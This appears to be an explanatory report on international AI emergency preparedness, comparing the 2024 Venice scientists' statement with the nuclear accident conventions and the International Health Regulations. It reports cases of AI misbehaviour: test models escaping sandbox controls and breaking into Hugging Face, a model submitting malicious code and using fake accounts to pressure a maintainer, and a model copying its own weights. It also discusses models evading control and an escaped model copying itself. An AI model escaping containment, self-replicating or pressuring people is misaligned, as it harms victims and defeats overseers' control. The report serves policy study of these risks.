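# International AI emergency preparedness: proposed agreements and institutions compared with official arrangements

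## What an AI emergency is and what preparing for one involves

International AI emergency preparedness is the work governments, companies and international bodies do in advance so they can respond together when an AI system causes serious harm or is about to. It includes written plans, duties to report, contact lines between states and legal powers to shut a system down. In 2023, scientists from China and the West began asking governments to work on it, and their fullest proposal is a 2024 statement from Venice. Its signatories included Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

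Governments have since had real cases to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing models for hacking ability when they got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which draws on the published investigations, reports that about seven hundred AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, took part over several days.

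### Incident, emergency, crisis

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. An incident is a near miss if it causes little or no harm but shows a way serious harm could happen. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a near miss from its own security tests, in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, but the institute treated the event as serious.

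Experts disagree about how broadly to define an AI "incident", and lawmakers have adopted different definitions. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), an account of a closed meeting of specialists in London, lists three points of dispute. Some definitions require proven damage, while others include near misses and hazards. Some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that worked as its makers intended. Some cover slow, diffuse effects, such as job losses from automation, that have no clear moment for raising an alarm. Near misses matter most for emergency planning, because a definition that requires damage excludes the warnings that come before it.

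An AI emergency is an incident so fast or so severe that ordinary procedures cannot deal with it. A company whose chatbot leaks customers' data can fix the fault and file a report, but if a model is disabling hospital networks faster than engineers can restore them, somebody needs the authority to act within the hour. A crisis is broader than an emergency because the disruption has spread into public services, markets or relations between states, and political leaders have to make the decisions.

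Whether an event is called an emergency depends on more than the damage it causes. Researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argue that framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a larger threat that calls for an exceptional response. Differences in framing could be dangerous between states, because the government of the country where a model was built may see an intrusion as a company's mistake while the victim's government sees it as an attack.

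### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. This wording is close to that in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND.

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased AI model. The trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with enough computers can run. During the test, the model finds a way onto the internet, rents computers from a cloud provider and copies its weights there. The copy keeps running after the company switches off its own machines. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use a similar case to show how much a government would have to settle at once: who would detect the copy,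 which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to intervene at the cloud provider or order a shutdown.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for more extreme cases, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face intrusion arguably fits the RAND wording, because for days oversight failed to contain the agents. It does not fit the report's narrower definition, because the agents' collective broke up when their runs ended. A treaty that used the narrower definition might not require anyone to report such an event.

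The experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite disagree about how likely the extreme version is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. There is laboratory evidence for one element of this scenario. In at least one study, researchers presented weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues conclude that managing the risk could require substantial preparation even while its likelihood and timing remain unclear.

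### From detection to review

Most emergency services follow a similar sequence. Someone detects the event and notifies whoever must act, responders assess its severity, contain it and restore normal service, and afterwards they review what went wrong. Planners divide this sequence differently. China's emergency management system has four stages, which officials have used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, and a Chinese standards committee, TC260, recently adopted a framework of that type for AI. AI adds difficulties at every stage, however the sequence is divided.

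Detection is the first of them. Anyone nearby can see a flood, but the early signs of trouble with a model tend to be in its developer's own records. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied a set of reporting criteria to ten documented incidents and variations on them. They found that, for most types of incident, only the developer could see the hazard before harm occurred, and that developers had the least institutional incentive to report it. Ten cases are a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Developers can also miss hazards. Somani and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently under test than in use, and that when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run and alter it with little oversight. In the British case, the malicious code was first found by the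 institute running the tests, not by the model's developer, Anthropic.

Notification means telling a named authority or another state about an incident, usually within a deadline. It requires someone to know whom to tell. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. OpenAI learned that the credentials already no longer worked because the attackers had used them, and only then found out that its own models were the attackers. Until then, each company had only part of the information. When an incident crosses borders, that information may also be split between legal systems. Participants at the London meeting noted that an incident in one country can come from a model developed in another and running on computers in a third. All three governments would then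 have reason to expect notification, but the developer might be required to notify only one of them.

The next step is to assess the incident and decide whether to escalate it, which means passing it to a higher level, from a company to a government or from one state to others. In the example of the escaped model, the developer knows that a copy has left but cannot see what it is doing on other people's machines, while the owners of those machines can see the damage but may not know that an AI system caused it. Planners try to shorten the debate over whether to escalate by agreeing on a trigger, a defined event or threshold that obliges someone to report or act. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to loss of control, and that experts did not agree on the best warning signs.

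Copying matters most at the containment stage, because copies of a model can run in data centres in many countries at once, and a government can order a shutdown only where its law applies. The company that understands the model best may have no access to the computers on which a copy is running. Somani and colleagues judge that firewalls and malware detection are still essential but may be insufficient, and containment may fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Delays at the earlier stages can therefore make containment harder.

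Recovery involves restoring services and confirming that the event is over. Confirming this could take far longer with an escaped model, since one surviving copy is enough to restart the emergency. Organisations that use the same model in other products also need to know about the fault. The Future Society reports that investigators often cannot determine which system was involved, how it had been modified or where else it might be running.

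For the review, outsiders need evidence that the developer holds. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI admitted two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This access was much better than none, but six days is very little time to study an episode in which the agents exchanged more than seventy thousand messages and files. Simon, who studied the same episode later, had to rely on secondary accounts because the full transcripts were unavailable.

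### Planning before the event

Preparing means making as many of these decisions as possible before an emergency, when nobody is in a hurry. The basic tool is the contingency plan, a written document, agreed in advance, that sets out who does what if a given event happens. In a preparedness agreement, states promise each other what each will have ready and do. Many proposals also give a role to a national AI safety authority, a body responsible for assessing or overseeing advanced AI, and place duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

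Chatham House argues that diplomacy is easier before an emergency, when governments need not find money at once or agree immediately on the most contentious questions. They can draft a framework and leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until it is time to approve it and bring it into force. This is a sensible way to begin talks, but it risks postponing the points on which a response would depend, and an emergency could arrive while the text is still a draft.

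Some experts object to planning for harms that have not yet occurred. At the London meeting, they argued that precautionary requirements can be burdensome, speculative and hard to sustain politically, and preferred to build capacity using evidence from actual incidents. Their opponents replied that some harms spread too quickly, or are too permanent, for anyone to learn from the first case.

Mengesha and colleagues raise a different problem, that planners may prepare for the wrong event. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. They propose asking which government abilities would help across many scenarios, and building those first. In their trial of the method, some loss-of-control scenarios required twelve of the thirteen abilities they had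 rated, with no substitute for any of the twelve, so lacking any one would defeat the response. They rated only thirteen of sixty-five abilities, each at most twice, and offer the numbers as an illustration. Still, the exercise suggests that a state with excellent reporting rules but no power over cloud providers may be hardly better off than one with neither.

### Unofficial dialogues

Much of the thinking about international plans comes from unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track II, between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. The Venice statement came out of one. Participants can try out ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to commit a state, and they can keep talking when relations between their governments are poor. For the same reason, their statements bind nobody, and their proposals take effect only if a government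 or company adopts them. The London meeting worked in a similar way, although its 36 experts, from 12 countries, included people from national AI institutes and international organisations. They spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them. The Future Society says the resulting recommendations gathered notable support, but does not claim consensus.

### Seven questions for any arrangement

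Expert proposals, laws and agreements between states are written very differently, but we can compare them by asking the same seven questions about each. A fire plan for an office building is a simple example that answers all seven.

| Question | A fire plan's answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Whoever sees the fire, the warden on each floor, the fire brigade |
| What triggers action? | A smoke detector goes off or someone presses an alarm button |
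| Who is told, and how fast? | Everyone in the building at once, by siren; the brigade within a minute or two |
| What information is shared? | Where the alarm started, the floor plan, who is missing |
| What may responders do? | Wardens may clear the floors; the brigade may force doors and cut the power |
| Has the arrangement been exercised or used? | Staff hold a drill twice a year, and last spring there was a real fire in the kitchen |
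| What follows if someone does not comply? | An inspector may fine the owner or close the building |

A lobby notice asking everybody to cooperate in case of fire answers none of these questions. More often, a building is partly prepared. It may have detectors, a siren and trained wardens, but also a locked door at the bottom of the stairs that nobody has found because nobody has held a drill. Whether arrangements have been exercised and used is therefore a separate question. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies similar tests: whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether exercises since 2024 have included AI scenarios, and whether responders have handled actual AI incidents since then. According to The Future Society, many organisations have AI incident response plans that they have never tested.

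Deciding what should trigger an emergency response requires as much care as rehearsing the response. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, compares AI incidents to fires because some start small and spread, like an untended campfire in a dry forest, while others are large from the start, like a blaze at an industrial plant. A threshold that counts only deaths or money lost will catch incidents that start large but miss those that start small until they have spread.

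The comparison with an office building breaks down over authority. The building has one owner and is covered by one fire brigade and one fire code, and the inspector's power to close it backs up the rest of the plan. No one has that power over a state that keeps an incident to itself, so an agreement between governments needs to give each of them some other reason to tell the others.

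## The scientists' proposal: the Venice statement of 2024

The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 suggested trade as one such reason. A country that ignored common safety standards could lose access to other countries' markets. Their statement was the third from roughly the same group in eleven months, and the first to ask governments for emergency agreements and contingency plans.

### The dialogues before Venice

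The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio works in Montréal and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They invited colleagues to Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, was a partner in the meeting and published the results in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Safe AI Forum has been the permanent host of the later meetings. It began as a project of the American nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme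 AI risks*.

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023). They wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They also wanted an AI system and all its copies to be shut down immediately if certain "red lines" were crossed, and governments to cooperate to create and maintain the ability to do this. This request about emergencies is stronger than anything in the Venice text. Governments would need to cooperate to shut down copies running abroad. The signatories did not say what the red lines were or who would order a shutdown.

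The scientists set out the red lines at their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five. No system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help, and none should act to gain undue power. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. And none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that officials could see the most advanced systems in their territory and stop dangerous ones from spreading. The link between safety rules and market access also dates from Beijing,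 where they proposed an international audit to decide whether a country's rules were good enough. These measures were all preventive, and the statement contains no procedure for responding after a system crosses a line.

The participants met in Venice to work on enforcing the red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting ran from 5 to 8 September in a building owned by the founder of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank that co-hosted the event. The participants published their statement on 16 September.

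The organisers, IDAIS, list 31 signatories in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio and Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined remotely. The signatories who were not scientists included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat. Sam Bowman worked at Anthropic, and Tang Jie was chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Two signatories held posts close to the work the statement describes: Kwok-Yan Lam ran Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui was a senior official at Singapore's digital technology agency. No minister or serving diplomat from the United States or China signed.

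### What the signatories proposed

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) consists of a short statement followed by longer recommendations. As an initial step, the short statement calls on each national government to set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its jurisdiction, and on these authorities to develop a global contingency plan together for severe cases. A government could set up its authority without waiting for a treaty. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

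Under the heading "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions", they listed what the national authorities would commit to:

- model registration and disclosures, which would tell an authority what powerful models exist and what their developers know about them;
- incident reporting;
- tripwires, which usually means triggers;
- contingency plans.

The signatories did not define any of these terms.

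The longer recommendations add an international body that would bring the national authorities together and help them develop and audit safety rules across jurisdictions. It would also ensure that states adopted a minimum set of preparedness measures, such as registration, disclosure and tripwires. The recommendations list incident reporting and contingency plans separately, as work for "experts and safety authorities". On a strict reading, the body would have to ensure that states register their models, but not that they have emergency plans. The separation may only be loose drafting, however, because the list of minimum measures is not exhaustive.

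The short statement and the recommendations also differ on whether there should be one global contingency plan or several plans. Governments writing a single plan would have to settle which country leads the response, but if each wrote its own, it could assume that another would lead. The two texts also differ on who makes the promise, which is the authorities in the short statement and states in the recommendations. A regulator can promise to exchange information under its existing powers, but it usually needs its government, and often a parliament, to give it new ones.

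The remaining two parts of the proposal deal with prevention and proof. Under a "Safety Assurance Framework", developers would have to show their national authority that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training or release continued. Monitoring would continue after release, possibly with central databases of incidents and automatic checks that shut a model down if someone runs it in a setting it was not designed for.

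The signatories also wanted international funds for research into verification, meaning ways for a state to check the safety claims of developers and, eventually, of other states. They had in mind independent audits, software that keeps records for auditors, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

Enforcement of the safety rules depends on this research. Under the recommendations, the international body might "over time" use verification to make sure states apply the framework at home, with incentives and penalties such as the loss of market access. Other countries would need evidence that a state had broken the rules before they could fairly shut out its companies, and in 2024 the methods for getting that evidence were still being researched.

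Even with good evidence, trade is poorly suited to emergencies. It works over months or years, and it has little force between countries that buy few AI services from each other. It could also discourage governments from reporting serious incidents, because a report may reveal that they failed to apply the standards, and they would have reason to hide that if the penalty were exclusion from foreign markets. Negotiators could address this by protecting states that report promptly, but the Venice text contains no such protection.

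### The seven questions

| Question | What the Venice text contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | National AI safety authorities, an international body that links them, frontier developers | Who leads when an incident affects several countries |
| What triggers action? | Tripwires; early-warning thresholds for a model's abilities | Any number or test; any trigger for an event already under way |
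| Who is told, and how fast? | Incident reporting | Who reports, to whom, and by when |
| What information is shared? | Registrations, disclosures, safety cases | What goes to other governments and what stays confidential |
| What may responders do? | Respond to incidents within their own jurisdiction | Any specific power, such as ordering a shutdown |
| Has the arrangement been exercised or used? | No mention of drills | Who would hold them, and how often |
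| What follows if someone does not comply? | Possible penalties, including loss of market access | Who decides, on what evidence, and from what date |

The signatories answered most fully the question of who must act. Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has copied itself to computers in another country, and that both governments have followed the Venice text to the letter. The company's home country would have an authority that had already registered the model and whose staff had met their counterparts abroad, which would be a real improvement. Tobin, who reported on the statement for the New York Times in September 2024, quotes one of the signatories, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, on what would happen if models began improving themselves: "who are you going to call?" Under the Venice text, officials would know whom to call, but not whether they had to, how soon, or what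 the person who answered was allowed to do.

The statement's triggers are not fully developed. Its early-warning thresholds apply to a model's capabilities, which a developer finds out by testing. They would help a regulator decide whether a company may release a model, but not whether an intrusion in progress is serious enough to alert a minister. The only threshold for events is the word "severe". The Beijing red lines come closer to defining one, but they include no figures either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. Whether this was the kind of cyberattack the scientists wanted to rule out depends on how large a loss counts as serious. The statement does not mention near misses.

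The Venice text proposes weaker powers than the Oxford text of 2023. It omits the earlier demand for a shared ability to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, and mentions only automatic shutdown, triggered by checks on a model while it runs. The signatories may have assumed that a contingency plan would cover shutdowns. Without an explicit power, though, an authority that detects a runaway model might have to depend on a cloud provider agreeing to help.

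The proposed body has no headquarters, budget, membership rules or voting procedure. Futurism, a technology news site, noted that the scientists had not said whether it would belong to the United Nations or be independent. The choice would affect who joins and how quickly the body could act. An organisation open to every state is slower to set up than a small club of countries with advanced AI, but a club could easily leave out one of the two countries that matter most. The only spending the signatories proposed was on research, with funds that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. The version in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine, has a target of one third instead, the same share recommended in the Oxford and Beijing statements for developers' spending on safety. The emergency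 section is nearly identical in both versions.

The recommendations on emergencies contain little about confidentiality, although the participants evidently discussed it. According to Tobin, the group wanted governments to be able to warn each other about risks without forcing companies or researchers to share proprietary information with competitors. The verification research was supposed to help by producing methods that protect privacy. An authority handling an incident cannot wait for those methods, so it would need a simpler rule on which technical details it may pass to a foreign government.

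### Was the text too vague?

Futurism approved of the recommendations but found the statement "relatively vague on what these exact risks are" and on how they might come about. The short statement covers the risks in only a sentence or two, which name loss of human control and malicious use as routes to catastrophe. The criticism is less fair to the document as a whole, because the recommendations refer to the Beijing red lines, which are more specific about what AI systems must not do. But the red lines only list forbidden abilities. Officials writing a contingency plan need to know roughly how an emergency might begin, who would notice it and how fast it might spread, and the Venice text covers none of this.

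There is a good case for a broad text. The signatories came from rival states, and nobody could have outvoted the others. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, who did not take part in the dialogue, told Tobin that both governments were "hugely suspicious of each other's intentions", and that each feared that if it slowed down for safety, the other would race ahead. A proposal for a secretariat in a particular city, or for inspectors with the right to enter a laboratory, would have given people on both sides something to reject. The technology was also changing quickly. Fu Hongyu, who directed AI governance at the research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba and also did not attend, told Tobin that regulating AI was unlike regulating a mature technology because nobody knew how AI would develop. A threshold fixed in 2024 might have been useless by 2026.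 The signatories also described the body as "a critical initial coordination mechanism" and wrote that states would have to go further.

Gardels places the dialogues in the tradition of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He credits those conferences with influencing several arms control treaties, beginning with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That was six years after the first conference, so by this standard nobody should have expected an agreement on AI within months. Gardels is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded the institute that co-hosted the meeting. The comparison also holds only if scientists have time to build trust slowly, and the Venice signatories wrote that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time.

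The need for agreement explains only some of the gaps. Many of the same people had agreed on five fairly specific red lines in Beijing six months earlier, so they could settle details across the geopolitical divide. One possible explanation is that the red lines restrict AI systems, which no government has to defend, whereas a reporting deadline or a shutdown power would impose a duty on Washington and Beijing. But some of the missing details would have placed little burden on either government. The signatories could have asked each authority to name a contact available at any hour, or to take part in a yearly joint exercise, without affecting either country's secrets or sovereignty.

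### Later statements

The organisers began promoting the proposal before the Venice meeting ended. Robinson and a group of policymakers joined on the second day, and the scientists presented the statement to them and discussed how governments might act on it. The scientists' later public statements did not include a draft of the contingency plan or of a charter for the body.

Their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. The participants warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to the summary by IDAIS, they called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, red lines whose observance other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. They again proposed an international body, but this time to coordinate standards and verification. The summary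 does not mention contingency plans or incident reporting. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose founder was one of the signatories, reports in its *Special Edition* newsletter that the group signed the statement on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, a large annual event where China's premier, Li Qiang, had given the opening speech.

A fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published the full text in May. By then the scientists were most worried about people using AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. They expected that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities previously limited to states. They thought some damage was likely because preparation had lagged.

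Their requests in London were more practical than those in Venice. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also asked countries with advanced AI, above all the United States and China, to share signs of AI-enabled attacks so that they could detect and disrupt them together. This is a form of notification between states, with a clearer subject than "incident reporting". But the London text does not repeat the call for a body of safety authorities or a global contingency plan, and it mentions loss of control only briefly, as one of the wider risks ahead. Three months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No criminal or terrorist had directed them, so an arrangement designed only for malicious users might not have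 covered the event, although the Venice proposal would have, despite its gaps.

The idea of an international body returned in October 2026, after that intrusion and other incidents. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an open letter from scientists in 34 countries, including the Venice signatories Hinton and Bengio. They proposed a body that would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually be made public. In the meantime, they said, developers should isolate such models from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. The letter does not seem to have come out of the dialogues, but it gives the body more specific tasks than the Venice text did. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio,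 did not sign it. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. He may be right, but governments may still need to tell each other about such failures, because the victim of an intrusion in another country needs a prompt warning whatever the cause.

### Whether governments used the proposal

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to IDAIS. They met senior officials again in Shanghai. Concordia AI reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private. But these accounts come from the organisers and people close to them, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit their government to anything.

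Ya-Qin Zhang made a stronger claim in FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, which quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He named no law or policy, and as one of the four founders he had an interest in the dialogues' reputation. The Venice statement had only just appeared, so his remark can be evidence only about the Oxford and Beijing statements.

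*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, similarly says that unofficial dialogues on risks such as misuse and loss of control informed later official negotiations. This is plausible, but informing a negotiation can mean anything from supplying a clause to producing one of many documents that diplomats received.

The order of events also makes the statement's influence hard to establish. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system to regulate AI safety in July, two months before Venice, and an influential Chinese standards group published a safety framework in the week before the scientists released their statement, as Tobin reported. Similar language in later Chinese policy may therefore come from discussions that both officials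 and scientists were drawing on.

The best argument that the dialogues had influence is indirect. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The researchers describe it as a significant victory for people in China who had long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and as an example of how ideas about AI safety developed internationally can spread between political systems without a treaty. They also considered the association's influence within China uncertain. The endowment's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement, so the study is not wholly independent. Still, it suggests that the dialogues may have helped people inside a government make an argument they already wanted to make.

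On 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the Venice meeting, government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network that looks much like the organisation the scientists had asked for. In its founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traces its origin to an agreement that governments had reached in Seoul in May, so the Venice statement cannot have been its origin. The members described themselves as technical organisations that would work together on the science of AI safety. The founding members included the United States, Britain and Singapore, whose institute's director had signed the Venice statement, but not China.

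## Emergency agreements for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

The members of that network agreed to work together on research. Governments have gone much further for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, promising to warn each other quickly when one occurs. Writers on AI often cite both arrangements as models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that both are meant to let states act together after prevention has failed. States commit in advance to notify each other, use compatible procedures and maintain a standing place to meet.

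### The nuclear conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries, and admitted the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off that day at a nuclear power station in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) traces two conventions to the accident, one on notification and one on assistance. Its member states adopted both on 26 September 1986. The notification convention took effect a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states.

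The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law edition) requires a state to notify others of an accident at a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel, if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could affect safety in another country. A state may therefore have to report an accident before any material escapes or anyone is hurt. The list does not include nuclear weapons, so a state may report an accident with a warhead but does not have to. The convention also sets no radiation dose above which a release counts, so the state where the accident happened has to judge whether the release could affect another country's safety.

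The state has to notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected at once ("forthwith"). The first message covers only what happened, when and where. The state then has to promptly provide more details, including the suspected cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather forecast, radiation readings and any measures to protect the public. It only has to share what it knows at the time, and has to send updates as it learns more. This is sensible, because a government cannot delay the first warning by arguing that its investigation is unfinished. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender supplied it in confidence. This rule is simple, and the Venice recommendations on emergencies barely cover the subject. Each state also has to name a contact point that is available at all times.

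The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a country that cannot cope alone ask any other party for help, even if the accident started elsewhere. The other party must decide promptly whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The requesting country directs the work on its own territory, while the foreign team keeps its own supervisor. The requesting country must also give the helpers immunity from arrest and prosecution for what they do on duty, and it may not sue them for damage. The helping state may charge for its services or waive the cost. Countries can opt out of the rules on immunity and claims when they join.

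Without these clauses, the two governments would have to negotiate each point while the accident was getting worse. An AI emergency could raise the same questions. If a model built abroad were disabling a country's hospital networks, the government might want the developer to send engineers. Someone would have to decide who gave those engineers orders, which confidential records they could see and who was liable if they made matters worse.

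### The incident centre and its exercises

The IAEA set up its Incident and Emergency Centre in 2005. According to the agency's brochure *Prepared to Respond*, the centre is open around the clock, can call on more than 200 trained staff and responds to about 40 events a year on average. It has more than 270 contact points in member states. The assistance convention requires its parties to identify, within their means, experts and equipment they could lend, but only 33 countries had registered any in the agency's network.

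The agency and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also developed a common scale for describing how serious a nuclear event is. Mengesha values such shared vocabulary because it lets officials in different countries interpret a report without first arguing over its terms. AI specialists have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

The IAEA holds about ten exercises a year at three levels of difficulty, and the largest take place every three to five years. In June 2025, Romania hosted one that simulated a severe accident at its Cernavodă power plant. More than 75 countries took part in the 36-hour exercise, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). They exchanged information and made decisions in real time, under added pressure from cyber threats and simulated social media. Neighbouring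 Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their measures to protect the public, and seven countries, including the United States, sent teams to practise measuring radiation from the air and on the ground.

China's nuclear medical emergency centre also took part, according to China CDC's *"ConvEx-3 (2025)" International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded* (2025). American and Chinese specialists can therefore rehearse the same emergency when an international body organises it. The participants' performance is harder to judge, because the IAEA announced a success on the day the exercise ended, before collecting their feedback.

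### Fukushima and an unexplained cloud

The conventions had their hardest test in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The IAEA's centre stayed in full response mode for 54 days. Japan reported the accident, but within days the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed information and flew to Tokyo to press for it. Secrecy was only part of the difficulty, because the plant's operator had also lost power to many of its instruments and did not know the state of the reactors.

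That June, while the response was still going on, the agency also launched a single secure website for emergency messages to replace two older ones, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*. Engineers had been developing the new site since 2009.

The conventions failed in another way in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. Scientists used the readings and wind data to trace it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at a large plant called Mayak. Russia denied that any accident had happened there, no government reported one to the IAEA, and outsiders could not make anyone explain the release. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify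 even if the plant was the source.

Enforcement of the notification convention is weak by design, with no fines or sanctions. If two states disagree about the convention, they first have to negotiate. If they haven't settled the dispute within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of this procedure when it joined.

### The International Health Regulations

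The International Health Regulations are binding rules that require states to report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The 1969 version covered six diseases, which governments later cut to cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often deadly lung disease, was not on the list when it appeared in southern China in late 2002, and China reported it to WHO only in February 2003. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might threaten other countries, whatever its cause. The new version took effect in 2007 and came to bind 196 states, including China and the United States.

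A state must notify WHO of a single case of any of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Governments decided in advance that one case was serious enough, so officials do not have to judge how bad the outbreak is. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea for their AI criteria.

For other outbreaks, officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. They must apply it to a second list of diseases, including cholera and Ebola, and to any other event that might be of international concern. The chart has four questions, and the state must notify if the answer to any two is "yes".

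On 31 December 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases from the outbreak that became the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Question in Annex 2 | What officials had announced or could see that day | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | 27 people were ill, seven of them severely | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Officials had not identified the cause | Yes |
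| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | They had found no clear sign that patients infected each other, but Wuhan had an international airport | Unclear |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | No country had imposed any yet, though SARS had disrupted travel | Unclear |

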